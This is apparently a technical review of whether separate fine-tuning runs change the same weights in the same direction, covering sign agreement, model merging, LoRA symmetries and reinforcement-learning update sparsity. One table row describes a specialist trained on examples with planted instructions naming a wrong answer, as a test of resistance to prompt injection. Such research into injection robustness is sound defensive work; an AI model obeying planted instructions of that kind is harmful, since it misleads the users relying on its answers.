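Runs that differ only in seed share their starting weights, training examples and optimiser, so their weight updates can agree for several reasons besides the behaviour they learn. The available comparisons show substantial agreement, but most of it has little to do with the particular skill being taught.

### Ten public models for one task

While testing TIES-merging, Yadav and colleagues compared models fine-tuned for the same task. They took ten public fine-tunes of BERT for each of three tasks: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and WNLI (what a pronoun refers to). They trimmed the updates and counted the weights that at least two models had moved in opposite directions. Conflicts increased as they compared more models, and reached about the same level as among models fine-tuned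 for different tasks. They suspected that a large network contains several subnetworks that can do a task equally well, so different runs can move the same weights in different directions.

The comparison is weak evidence for this. The public models probably differed in learning rate and training length as well as seed. The models for different tasks were (IA)³ fine-tunes of another network, so the two sets of conflict rates aren't directly comparable. As with different tasks, chance alone would produce many conflicts. For ten randomly trimmed updates, they would occur at about 41% of the weights.

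When the researchers trimmed less, the conflict rate rose to almost 80%. Ten untrimmed updates with random signs would conflict at 99.8% of the weights, so if the 80% applies to nearly untrimmed updates, their signs agreed far more than chance would predict. Gaussian updates with a pairwise cosine similarity slightly above 0.5 would agree about as much.

Some of that agreement may come from weights that training never changed. About 21% of BERT's weights are in a table with one row for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If a word never occurs in the training examples, its row gets no gradient, so without weight decay it stays exactly the same in every run. Three small datasets would leave many rows unused, and the unchanged weights in those rows can't conflict between runs.

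The researchers also merged the ten models for each task and measured accuracy on that task.

| Task | Plain average of weights | TIES-merging | Task arithmetic | Combining the ten models' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 59.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
| MRPC | 78.2 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| WNLI | 56.3 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 45.1 |

TIES and task arithmetic scored within a point of each other on every task, so resolving sign conflicts made little difference. The WNLI scores are hard to interpret because always giving the more common answer scores 56.3.

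Plain averaging and task arithmetic move the weights in the same direction and differ only in how far. If every model's update consisted of the same useful changes plus its own noise, the average would contain the useful changes in full. But the average did badly on RTE, and moving further added 12 points, so the ten models probably shared only some of their useful changes. Mismatched output layers may also have hurt the average, since each fine-tune of BERT normally starts with a new random output layer.

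### One base model, four seeds and five specialists

Khan and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison. Their base model, Laya, reads a text and a question with several described options, then picks an option in a single forward pass without generating text. They fine-tuned it for four epochs on 2,818 synthetic examples that a language model had written and labelled. This plain recipe raised accuracy on general test questions from 72.9% to 92.6%.

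They did four runs of this recipe with different seeds and also trained five kinds of specialist, each with one change to the data or training. The table compares each specialist with the first plain run on the specialist's own skill.

| Specialist | Change to the recipe | Seeds | Skill tested | Plain run | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed options | Extra examples with rewritten option names | 3 | Accuracy when option names are attached to the wrong descriptions | 32.7% | 82.3% |
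| HR | Extra requests to sort under 12 personnel labels | 1 | Accuracy on new requests | 84.2% | 90.8% |
| Injection | Extra examples with a planted instruction naming a wrong answer | 1 | Accuracy despite new planted instructions | 86.8% | 95.3% |
| Long context | Extra examples padded with filler | 1 | Accuracy with new filler | 66.4% | 91.5% |
| No shuffling | Options always in the same order | 3 | Share of decisions that survive reordering | 92.8% | 88.6% |

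Measured from the starting weights, the updates of two runs with the same recipe had an average cosine of 0.42. For runs with different recipes, it was 0.41. The arcsine formula converts these cosines to sign agreement of 63.8% and 63.4%. (All of these were full fine-tunes. LoRA runs can have a cosine near zero even when they compute nearly the same function, as *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* found.)

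The signs of the weight updates in the three renamed-options runs agree well above chance, but they agree almost as well with those in runs trained without renamed options. Nearly all of the shared movement must therefore come from something the recipes have in common. A researcher with only the three renamed-options runs could not make this comparison and might conclude that the agreeing weights handle renamed options.

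The agreement could still reflect a learned behaviour, because every run learned to make this general kind of decision, and the specialists that added examples shared 79% to 86% of their training data with the plain recipe. The comparison rules out the specialist skills as the main source of agreement, but it can't separate the general skill from common drift.

The overall cosine tracks what a model has learned poorly. A joint model trained on all the specialists' examples matched or exceeded the specialists on all four skills that specialist training had improved. Yet its update had a cosine of 0.47 with the average specialist update, while plain runs, which had no specialist training, averaged 0.54. The joint run took about twice as many steps, and the extra noise may explain its lower cosine.

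### How much of an update is the specialist skill?

Khan and colleagues subtracted a plain run from each specialist run to isolate the specialist's own changes, using a different plain run each time to avoid the shared-reference artefact. The resulting differences had a cosine between seeds of 0.04 for the renamed-options recipe and 0.02 for the no-shuffling recipe. As a control, they compared differences across the two recipes, again from different seeds, and the cosine was also 0.02.

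Their estimate that the recipe accounts for about 3% of a specialist's difference from a plain run comes from these cosines, but the control suggests a lower figure. Two unrelated random vectors of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.00005, so chance does not explain the control's 0.02. If something unrelated to the recipes produced it, subtracting it leaves only about 2% for the renamed-options recipe and nothing for the no-shuffling recipe. However, both recipes change how the training examples present their options, so the two differences may share some real learning. Subtracting the control would then remove part of the signal.

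The subtraction itself leads to an error in the other direction. Write r for the recipe's own changes, m for the specialist run's noise and n for the plain run's noise. The difference is r + m − n, so the cosine between seeds estimates

‖r‖² / (‖r‖² + ‖m‖² + ‖n‖²)

The plain run contributes roughly half of the noise. Subtracting the exact average of many plain runs instead would raise a share of 2% to about 4%, and a share of 4% to about 8%.

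The output layers also complicate the estimate. They hold 6% of the weights but account for about half of the squared difference, so they strongly affect every cosine. If they contain none of the specialist skill, as one of the paper's later tests suggests, the signal's share in the rest of the network is about twice as high. The estimate is therefore best read as a few per cent.

Even so, this small share raised accuracy on renamed options from 33% to 82%. It would be very hard to find by comparing signs, because a cosine of 0.04 corresponds to only 51.3% sign agreement. If the signal were spread evenly over all the weights, each weight would have the right sign in only about 58% of runs, even after subtraction had removed all the common movement.

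The researchers did not count signs for these paired differences. Their figures of 66.5% sign agreement for all entries and 88.4% for large ones come from specialists that were all measured against the same plain run. Each pair of specialists had 337 to 341 million changed entries in common.

The distances between their models show that the shared plain run can account for this. Half the average squared distance between two plain runs estimates the squared length of one run's noise. Dividing that by the product of the lengths of two specialist differences gives the cosine that the shared run alone would produce. This cosine averages 0.45 over all ten pairs of specialists, which matches the measured value. Little of the agreement is therefore left to attribute to the specialists themselves, even though two thirds of their signs agree.

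### What happened when they merged the specialists

Khan and colleagues then merged the four specialists that had improved at their own skill, by adding combinations of their differences to the first plain run. For each merge, the table shows the average share of the specialists' gains that it kept, the change in general accuracy and the share of all test decisions that changed. The estimates of gains kept are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 38% to 64% for the plain average and 50% to 76% for standard TIES.

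| Merge | Gain kept | General accuracy (points) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% dropped at random, no rescaling | 22% | +0.2 | 3.6% |
| Trimming to 20%, no election | 31% | +0.5 | 5.2% |
| Plain average | 52% | +1.7 | 8.8% |
| Election, no trimming | 59% | +1.9 | 10.4% |
| Standard TIES | 64% | +1.5 | 11.0% |
| Half the sum | 75% | +1.1 | 13.4% |
| TIES scaled up by half | 76% | +1.1 | 13.4% |
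| Full sum | 42% | −9.0 | 24.1% |
| Full sum with DARE, 90% dropped | 38% | −9.5 | 25.0% |

Merges that changed more decisions kept more of the gains, up to a point, regardless of method. Half the sum of the updates, which involves no trimming or voting, did as well as the best version of TIES. Sign election therefore seems to beat the plain average because it moves the weights further, as in the original TIES experiments. The joint model did much better than any merge, with 120% of the gains for one seed and 116% for the other.

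The full sum probably fails because the specialist differences are all measured from the same plain run. Each difference contains that run's noise with the sign reversed, so adding four of them to the plain run cancels its noise once and then subtracts it three more times. Based on the distances between the models, the sum would have about 14 times the squared noise of a single run, while the plain average would have about a third as much as a single run. DARE can't fix this, because on average it preserves the sum of the updates, including the reversed noise.

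By the same calculation, about three quarters of the squared length of the summed differences would be the plain run's noise with its sign reversed. At most weights, the elected sign would therefore be the opposite of that noise, and the four specialists would agree on it without having learned anything in common.

When the merge used the plain average, it kept 51% or 52% of the gain on renamed options, whichever of the three renamed-options seeds it included. But the average share of the gain it kept over all four skills varied from 46% to 55% depending on the seed, and from 42% to 66% when the merge used the full sum. So the part of the weight update that differs between seeds can affect other skills even when it doesn't affect the one being taught.

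### A constant angle between seeds

In *Model Stock* (2024), Jang, Yun and Han fine-tuned CLIP many times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared the updates layer by layer. Within each layer, the updates from different seeds had almost the same length, and every pair was separated by almost the same angle. This held across several kinds of network, two optimisers and different datasets.

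The signal-plus-noise model predicts about the same cosine, and so about the same angle, for every pair of runs. Pure noise would also give a constant angle, of 90 degrees, so constancy alone doesn't show that the runs learned anything in common. The size of the angle measures the shared movement.

The size of the angles depended on the part of the network and the length of training. Bias terms, which are constants added to a layer's outputs, and the final classification layer had smaller angles than the large weight matrices. The angles also shrank steadily during training, so agreement can be lower after one epoch than after ten, even for the same task and recipe.

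Jang and colleagues used the angle to decide how far to trust an average of N runs. They multiply the average update by

t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

Under the signal-plus-noise model, t is the share of the average's squared length that is signal. With the cosine of 0.42 from Khan and colleagues' plain runs, t would be 0.59 for two runs and 0.74 for four. Multiplying by t pulls the average back towards the pretrained weights, and the pull is stronger when more noise remains.

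On one version of CLIP, their method scored 84.1% on ImageNet, against 82.8% for an ordinary fine-tune. On unusual kinds of test images, such as sketches, the average score rose from 56.6% to 61.0%. Khan and colleagues also averaged seeds without losing accuracy. The average of their four plain runs scored 92.5%, against 92.1% for the individual runs, and averaging pairs of renamed-options runs raised accuracy on renamed options from 83.4% to 85.0%.

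These results are what we would expect if the run-specific part of the updates is mostly noise, but averaging could also work if each run had found its own way to produce the behaviour. When the effects of small weight changes roughly add up, half of one solution plus half of another produces the full behaviour. An averaged model that performs well therefore doesn't show that the useful changes were the same across runs, although one that performs badly, like the average of the ten BERT models on RTE, does suggest that they differed.

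In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) applied the Model Stock rule to 2,415 pairs from 70 CLIP models trained with different settings. Only some pairs produced a merged model that beat the better of its two members on both ordinary and unusual images, and the updates in those pairs tended to be well aligned. Choosing models by the cosine similarity between their updates worked about as well as choosing them by accuracy on held-out data.

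The learning rate may partly explain the link between alignment and merge accuracy here. A high rate can make an update noisier and the model worse, which would lower both the cosine and the accuracy of any merge that includes that model. The same researchers also split each layer's update into directions, ranked them by strength and removed the weakest. Accuracy fell even when the remaining directions held 95% of the squared length, so a shared component that makes up a few per cent of an update could be important, as it was for Khan and colleagues' specialists.

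### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. They then examined a different kind of agreement, whether different runs change the same weights.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-weight version of Llama twice with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, changing the random seed between runs. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected if the changed weights had been random in each run.

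The researchers repeated the comparison with different data, and again with the seed, data and algorithm all changed. Each cell in the table gives the overlap as a share of the first run's changed weights, then as a share of the second's.

| What differed | Measured overlap | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% |
| Data | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% |

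This overlap measures which weights changed, not the sign of the change, so a weight that one run raises and the other lowers still counts. Changing the data did not bring the overlap closer to chance. It was 1.6 times the random level with different seeds, 1.8 times with different data, and 2.6 times with everything changed. These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the ratio can go higher when a run changes fewer weights. Still, they suggest that the overlap mainly reflects the pretrained model rather than what the runs learned.

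Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, reached this conclusion more directly. They compared five public models that different groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight base, using different data and reinforcement-learning methods. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights both had changed by the number at least one had changed. In the layer block they report, this ratio was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The shared changes formed stripes along particular rows or columns. When the researchers rotated a model's weight matrices in a way that left its outputs unchanged, the overlap disappeared.

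Rounding also affects which weights count as changed. Reinforcement learning runs usually store the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding removes any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. An update of 0.00001 can therefore change a weight of 0.001 but not one of 0.1.

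The underlying updates can affect many more weights than the stored bfloat16 values show. Many systems also keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), the 32-bit update can change nearly all the weights even when about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stay the same between synchronisations. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), only 0.4% to 0.5% of the stored weights of a 1.7-billion-weight model changed at each step. Zhu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity.

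Rounding could create overlap between runs that learn unrelated things, because every run starts from the same weights and rounding is less likely to erase updates to the small ones. Suppose half the weights are small enough to change in 66% of runs and the other half change in only 7%, independently in each run. Each run would then change about 37% of the weights, and two runs would overlap by about 60%, the figure Mukherjee and colleagues measured. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot fully explain the overlap and that training also steers updates towards particular regions. The rotation test doesn't separate the two causes, since rotating a matrix also changes the sizes of its individual weights.

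Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This fixed tolerance hides a one-step bfloat16 change in weights smaller than about 0.002, which is why Zhu and colleagues criticise it. Using a rule equivalent to exact equality, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning.

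The changed weights appear to be enough to produce the behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models had slightly higher average scores than the originals, 41.9 against 40.3 in one case and 72.2 against 69.8 in the other. But each set of weights came from a complete run on the same data, so the test doesn't show that the weights changed in several runs would be enough, or that those weights matter more than the others.

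### Where common drift comes from

Weight decay is the simplest source of drift to calculate. At every step, it shrinks each weight by a small fraction, in addition to whatever the gradient does. With learning rate η and weight-decay setting d, K steps of decay alone give

θ(after) = (1 − ηd)ᴷ θ(before) ≈ (1 − ηdK) θ(before)

All positive weights decrease and all negative weights increase in every run, whatever the task. The table gives the total pull toward zero for some plausible settings, assuming the learning rate falls linearly to zero, so that its average is half its starting value.

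| Training run | Steps | Highest learning rate | Weight decay | Total shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on ImageNet | 25,000 | 0.00003 | 0.1 | 3.7% |
| Short fine-tune, stronger decay | 1,400 | 0.000025 | 0.1 | 0.18% |
| Short fine-tune, weaker decay | 1,400 | 0.000025 | 0.01 | 0.018% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.005% |

The first row uses the learning rate, weight decay and ten epochs of Jang and colleagues, with an assumed batch of 512 images. The two short fine-tunes use the number of examples and the main learning rate of Khan and colleagues, in batches of eight. Khan and colleagues' plain update was 0.44% as long as the weight vector, so a shrinkage of 0.18% would make up about 16% of the update's squared length, or well over a third of what the runs had in common. With the weaker decay, it would make up less than 0.2% of the squared length. Weight decay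 can therefore be a major or a negligible cause of agreement, depending on how strong it is set to be. In the reinforcement-learning example, its pull on the weights is far too small to register in bfloat16, so it can't explain the overlap between those runs.

Weights that no training example uses are an extreme case. If a word is missing from the examples, its row in the vocabulary table has zero gradient and only weight decay moves it. In a sufficiently precise number format, each entry's update would have the same sign in every run, so even the strictest consensus mask would include the whole row. This source of agreement is easy to detect because the updates always have the opposite sign to the starting weights.

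The optimiser can also turn a weak shared tendency into strong agreement. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Two weights with steady gradients of 0.1 and 0.0001 therefore move about equally far. Plain gradient descent would move the first a thousand times as far, because the loss is a thousand times as sensitive to it.

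Suppose a weight's average gradient is a tenth as large as the gradient's random variation from step to step. If the steps are independent, Adam with learning rate η moves the weight by about 0.1η per step in a consistent direction and by about η at random. After 100 steps, the consistent and random movements are both about 10η, and the weight's total update has the expected sign in 84% of runs. After 1,000 steps, the consistent movement is about 100η and the random movement about 32η, so the update has the expected sign in 99.9% of runs. This would explain why the angles in *Model Stock* shrank during training. It also means that an update can have the same sign in nearly every run even if the weight hardly affects the loss.

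The format of the data gives all the runs something to learn besides the intended behaviour. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, every example had a question, a list of options with descriptions and then a text, and every run had to adapt to that layout. Fine-tuning a language model to answer in short sentences, or to end each answer in a certain way, would have a similar effect whatever the content of the answers. In Altaf's preference-training experiment, randomly swapping the labels left the update directions the same, which shows how much of an update can depend on features of the data other than the intended behaviour.

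## Can two runs learn the same behaviour with different signs?

Two runs can learn the same behaviour while moving many weights in opposite directions, because different sets of weight changes can have the same effect on a network's outputs. This is close to the normal case for LoRA. Conversely, common drift makes the signs agree across runs even without a shared behaviour.

### Different changes with the same effect

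The simplest example is a pair of parallel weights, which receive the same input x and feed the same output:

output = w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

Only the sum of the two weights affects the output. If a behaviour needs the sum to rise by 0.06, one run can change the weights by +0.03 and +0.03, another by +0.08 and −0.02, and a third by −0.01 and +0.07. All three networks compute the same thing, but neither weight moves in the same direction in every run.

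Gradient descent alone would raise each weight by 0.03, because both have the same gradient. Runs diverge when something affects the two weights differently, such as dropout switching off one path at a time, or inputs that are similar but not identical. Training keeps correcting errors in the weights' sum but barely constrains their difference, so random changes to the difference can build up.

The sign of each weight's update becomes less reliable as more weights share a change. Suppose a behaviour needs a total change of 1, split evenly across parallel weights, and each weight also makes a random Gaussian movement of typical size 0.1 that cancels out in the total. With 10 weights, each weight's update has the expected sign in 84% of runs. With 100 weights, that falls to 54%, and two runs would agree on only 50.3% of the signs on average, although both make the same total change.

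Networks also multiply weights together, because the output of one layer is the input of the next. Suppose an output depends on the product uv of two weights that both start at zero. Moving both to +0.2 or both to −0.2 gives the same product, 0.04. Both gradients are zero at the start, so noise determines whether the pair moves up or down.

When u and v start away from zero, the starting point usually determines which way each one moves. From u = v = 0.5, the gradient pushes both factors up. Moving both down would first shrink the product, and would raise it above its original 0.25 only once both had passed −0.5. Signs can still differ through smaller trade-offs between the factors. From u = 2 and v = 1, the product reaches 2.2 if u rises to 2.2 and v stays at 1, or if u falls to 1.9 and v rises to about 1.16.

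### Reordered units and a shared start

As Song and Zheng noted, a network's hidden units can also swap places without affecting what it computes. Suppose unit 1 detects exclamation marks and unit 2 detects question marks. Fine-tuning strengthens the first unit's connection to the output by 0.1 and weakens the second's by 0.1. If the two units were in the opposite order, the same training would give the update at each position the opposite sign from before.

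Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, describe this freedom for attention heads, the parts of a language or image model that combine information from different positions. A head compares two lists of numbers, called queries and keys, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Reordering both lists in the same way, or flipping the sign of the same entry in both, leaves the result unchanged. A head with 64 entries per list therefore has 64! × 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁰⁸) equivalent arrangements.

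Fine-tuning from shared pretrained weights removes most of this problem, because every run starts with the same arrangement and its weights would have to change a lot to reach another. If two units have unrelated weight vectors of equal length, turning one into the other takes a change √2 times as long as either vector. In Khan and colleagues' model, the whole update was less than a three-hundredth of that length.

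Agreement between runs disappears when they start from different weights. Kawamoto and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for eight image tasks on seven versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different pretraining. Updates for the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.0002 between versions, compared with 0.42 between separate runs on one version. The versions probably also differ in what their units detect, so differences in the order of the units may not be the only cause.

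Runs that start from the same weights can still divide a change differently among parallel weights, because all the divisions in the first example are close to that starting point.

### Why LoRA updates look unrelated

LoRA adds a second source of disagreement because it represents each update as a product of two matrices, BA. If B and A both change sign, the product stays the same. More generally, BA = (BC)(C⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix C, so two runs can have very different factors and identical updates.

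In a simple case, A and B are single numbers whose product has to reach 0.1, and B starts at zero while A starts at a random value. With very small steps of gradient descent, a run that starts with A = 0.5 ends with B ≈ 0.19 and A ≈ 0.53. A run that starts with A = −0.5 ends with B ≈ −0.19 and A ≈ −0.53. Each factor moves in opposite directions in the two runs, but the update is their product, which is the same in both, so sign agreement has to be measured on the product.

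Even the products may hardly agree, because a random A that changes little during training confines each run's update to its own input directions. If the input has n numbers and the adapter has rank r, the update can respond to only r of the n possible directions.

The expected overlap between two such sets of directions follows from symmetry. Let P₁ and P₂ be the matrices that project an input onto each run's r directions. Their overlap is

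tr(P₁P₂)/r

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they are all at right angles. Averaged over all random choices, P₂ favours no direction and equals (r/n) times the identity matrix, so the expected overlap is r/n. For rank 16 and width 4,096, that is 1/256, or about 0.4%. If B follows the same gradient in both runs, the expected cosine between the two updates is also about r/n, which the arcsine formula converts to 50.1% sign agreement.

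Such updates can still do the same job. The table gives an invented case with four inputs and rank 1.

| Run | A | B | Update BA | Response to (1, 1, 1, 1) | Response to (0, 1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 2 | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 2 | −2 |

The two updates have a cosine of zero and agree on two of four signs, as expected by chance. If the data mostly contain inputs like (1, 1, 1, 1), the runs behave alike. They differ on inputs like (0, 1, 0, −1), but this matters only if such inputs occur.

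A fixed random A also limits what a vote over many runs can detect. Suppose unrestricted training would change all 4,096 weights in a row by equal amounts. With rank 16, each entry of the LoRA update would match the sign of that change in only 52.5% of runs. For a weight's sign to match in about 85% of runs, its change would have to be a quarter of the Euclidean norm of the whole row's change. A consensus mask would therefore find weights that dominate their row and miss changes spread over many weights.

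### How far A really stays fixed

Several experiments support the idea that A mostly keeps its starting values. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on classification and summarisation. The trained A matrices were very similar when they had started with the same values. With different starting values, they had little in common even for the same task, and the B matrices were more alike. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024), starting A at zero and B at random values reversed this pattern, so the difference between A and B comes largely from how training starts. According to *SEQR* (2025), a theoretical analysis from 2024 found that LoRA should work about as well with a frozen random A as with a trained one.

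But *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) confirmed that A does change during training, and the cosines between seeds suggest that the change can matter. The adapters in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* had rank 4 on image models of width 1,024, so r/n is 0.004. Their cosines of 0.14 to 0.24 are at least 35 times as large, probably because training turned each run's A towards input directions useful for the task.

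Nikolich and colleagues compared the input and output sides of their LoRA updates separately across two seeds. The strongest output direction agreed at 0.99, but the strongest input direction agreed at only 0.07. This fits how LoRA is initialised. The output matrix B starts at zero and takes its directions from a gradient that the runs largely share, while the random starting values of the input matrix A determine the input directions. The average of the two seeds' updates had almost the same loss as either update alone, so the runs had apparently found compatible solutions.

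The random start can outweigh differences in what the runs learn. Nikolich and colleagues found a cosine of 0.996 between a run trained on all example solutions and one trained only on the correct ones when both used the same seed, compared with 0.07 to 0.36 between runs with different seeds. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for adapters trained on microscope images. Adapters with the same seed but different training images had relative differences of 0.21 to 0.39, while those with the same images but different seeds had differences of about 1.1. The paper concludes that the distance between adapters with different seeds is not a valid measure of noise when comparing adapters.

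Giving every run the same starting A would make LoRA updates easier to compare. Sharing A would not create agreement by itself, because unrelated B matrices would still produce unrelated products. However, the resulting mask would be specific to one random A. The comparison would also need control runs with that same A, since runs that learn different things can agree strongly when they share a starting point.

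These effects make it harder to interpret the cosine of 0.42 that Kawamoto and colleagues measured between runs on one model and task. In a simplified model with a fixed gradient, Kawamoto and colleagues prove that runs with independent random starts have a positive cosine on average, because every update moves against the same gradient, but the proof doesn't establish its size. For their rank of 16 and width of 768, r/n is only 0.02, so a cosine of 0.42 implies either that training moved A far from its starting values or that the runs shared some of those values.

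Their results for different tasks are more encouraging for the proposal. Two updates for different tasks on the same model had an average cosine of only 0.014, so most of the agreement at 0.42 was specific to the task. Changing the recipe barely lowered the cosine in the full fine-tunes of Khan and colleagues, but those recipes shared most of their training data, whereas Kawamoto and colleagues' tasks ranged from handwritten digits to satellite photographs. Despite the low cosine between tasks, comparing an update only with updates for other tasks was always enough to identify which of the seven starting models it came from.

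### Unrelated updates with nearly the same effect

Two sets of measurements from 2026 compare LoRA runs by their weights and by what they do. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues trained their rank-16 adapters with 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs at successive stages of the computation.

| Change relative to the original model | Average agreement between seeds |
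|---|---|
| Weights | 0.026 |
| Output of a single adapted module | 0.151 |
| Activations after one layer | 0.355 |
| Activations after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Activations at layer 32, which feeds the predictions | 0.860 |
| Predicted brain responses | 0.934 |

The arcsine formula converts the first figure to 50.8% sign agreement, barely above chance. The updates were large enough to matter, since the largest singular value of an update (its strongest effect on any input) was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the original matrix. The part of the predictions that varied between seeds had a correlation of −0.003 with the real brain responses, so it contained no useful information about them.

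Agreement increases between the first two rows because real inputs don't use all directions equally, as in the four-input example. It increases further with depth, where the effects of many modules add up. By layer 8, measured agreement was 0.43 to 0.54, compared with the 0.82 to 0.87 expected if each layer's disagreement were independent noise. The differences between seeds therefore persist through several layers before the runs converge on similar activations.

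*Platonic Task Arithmetic* found the same contrast in image-text models. It summarises the effect of fine-tuning in a table, called a descriptor, with one row per image and one column per text label. Each entry is the change in the model's similarity score for that image and label, so two models with similar descriptors have changed their judgements in similar ways.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on satellite photographs and on textures, with three seeds for each combination, which gave 18 pairs of seeds. Within each pair, the weight updates had a cosine of 0.14 to 0.24, which corresponds to only 54% to 58% sign agreement, while the descriptors had a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97. Descriptors for different tasks on the same model had an average cosine of only 0.23, which suggests that the high values are not automatic, though that average came from a broader set of images and labels.

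So two runs can learn almost the same behaviour with almost unrelated signs. This evidence is specific to LoRA. Full fine-tuning has no randomly initialised A matrix to make updates differ between runs, which is consistent with its higher cosine similarity between seeds.

### Directions, activations and features

If single weights are the wrong unit, agreement may be clearer in larger ones. Singular value decomposition splits an update into patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of updates to two small language models. Runs with different seeds overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32 on one model and 0.34 to 0.51 on the other, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for random directions. On the second model, runs on different data overlapped by 0.12 to 0.13, so about a quarter to a third of the agreement between seeds did not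 depend on training on the same data.

Singular directions can agree across runs far above chance, but drift common to the runs affects them too. In Altaf's experiment with swapped preference labels, the overlap was 0.28 between two seeds trained on genuine labels and 0.27 between a run trained on genuine labels and one trained on swapped labels.

The directions of finished weight matrices are even weaker evidence of a behaviour. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, found that fine-tuning barely changes the leading singular directions of pretrained weights. They swapped the top 30 directions between BERT models fine-tuned for different tasks with little loss of performance, while random replacements clearly reduced it. Some large updates also lined up closely with these directions. Two runs may therefore share a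 direction because the pretrained model already had it.

Voting on signs also requires care here, because a pattern's input and output directions can both flip sign without changing the matrix. Yu, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring the sign of each match, and Decom-Renorm-Merge avoids it by decomposing all the updates together.

Activations are easier to compare across runs than weight updates, because different weight changes can push activations in the same direction. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) uses the average difference in activations between a trained and an untrained model as the direction for a belief, and compares that direction between seeds. Adding the direction to the untrained model's activations shifted its answers about the beliefs by up to 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points in three models. Such a direction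 can reproduce part of a behaviour, but it doesn't identify which weights produce that behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders offer a finer division. They are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. In one informal check, a researcher fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with three seeds each and listed the 200 features that changed most in each run. The three Llama lists shared 145 features, and the three Qwen lists shared 158. Even with a dictionary of only 10,000 features, three random lists of 200 would share fewer than one feature on average.

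The researcher had earlier linked ten features in each model to misaligned behaviour. All ten appeared in every Llama list, but only five appeared in every Qwen list. The researcher ran the check quickly in reply to a reader's comment and described it as preliminary. It did not include models fine-tuned on other kinds of data, so the overlap could include features that any similar fine-tune would change.

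Such comparisons also need the same autoencoder for all the runs, because the features depend on the autoencoder's own seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two autoencoders with different seeds had matching directions for 92% of their features when each autoencoder had 512 features, but only 54% when each had 32,768.

Runs tend to agree more as the comparison moves from weights towards outputs, but that agreement becomes less useful for locating a behaviour. Runs that have all learned a behaviour must give similar outputs when tested for it, and that similarity doesn't show which weights are responsible.

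### Interpreting low sign agreement

Low sign agreement is poor evidence that two runs learned different behaviours. A researcher has to compare the runs' outputs to find out whether they did. If the outputs match, the low agreement is evidence that the behaviour does not need the same weights to move in the same direction each time.

It also doesn't rule out a small set of weights that move consistently, as in the earlier example where only 1% of the entries carried the signal.

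Low agreement limits what a consensus mask can achieve with few runs. If the cosine is 0.026 and the entries are Gaussian, five runs would all agree on the sign of about 7.3% of entries, compared with 6.25% by chance. Roughly six in seven entries in the mask would therefore be there by chance, even if all five runs had learned the behaviour equally well.

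## How can one test whether the agreeing weights carry the behaviour?

To test whether a consensus mask selects the weights behind a behaviour, a researcher has to change those weights in a trained model and measure the effect. A fair test also needs runs that never learned the behaviour, a run that was not used to build the mask, and other masks for comparison. The design below is based on what is known about common drift, shared controls and random dropping, and is not a published protocol.

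### Training runs in pairs

Suppose the behaviour is ending every answer with a question to the user, which is narrow and easy to count. Twelve runs with different seeds train on answers that end this way. Twelve control runs train on the same prompts and answers, except that a statement of similar length replaces the final question. Both sets use the same number of steps, learning rate and weight decay, so that the controls share as much of the common drift as possible.

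Each behaviour run then has its own control subtracted:

D(r) = Δ(behaviour, r) − Δ(control, r)

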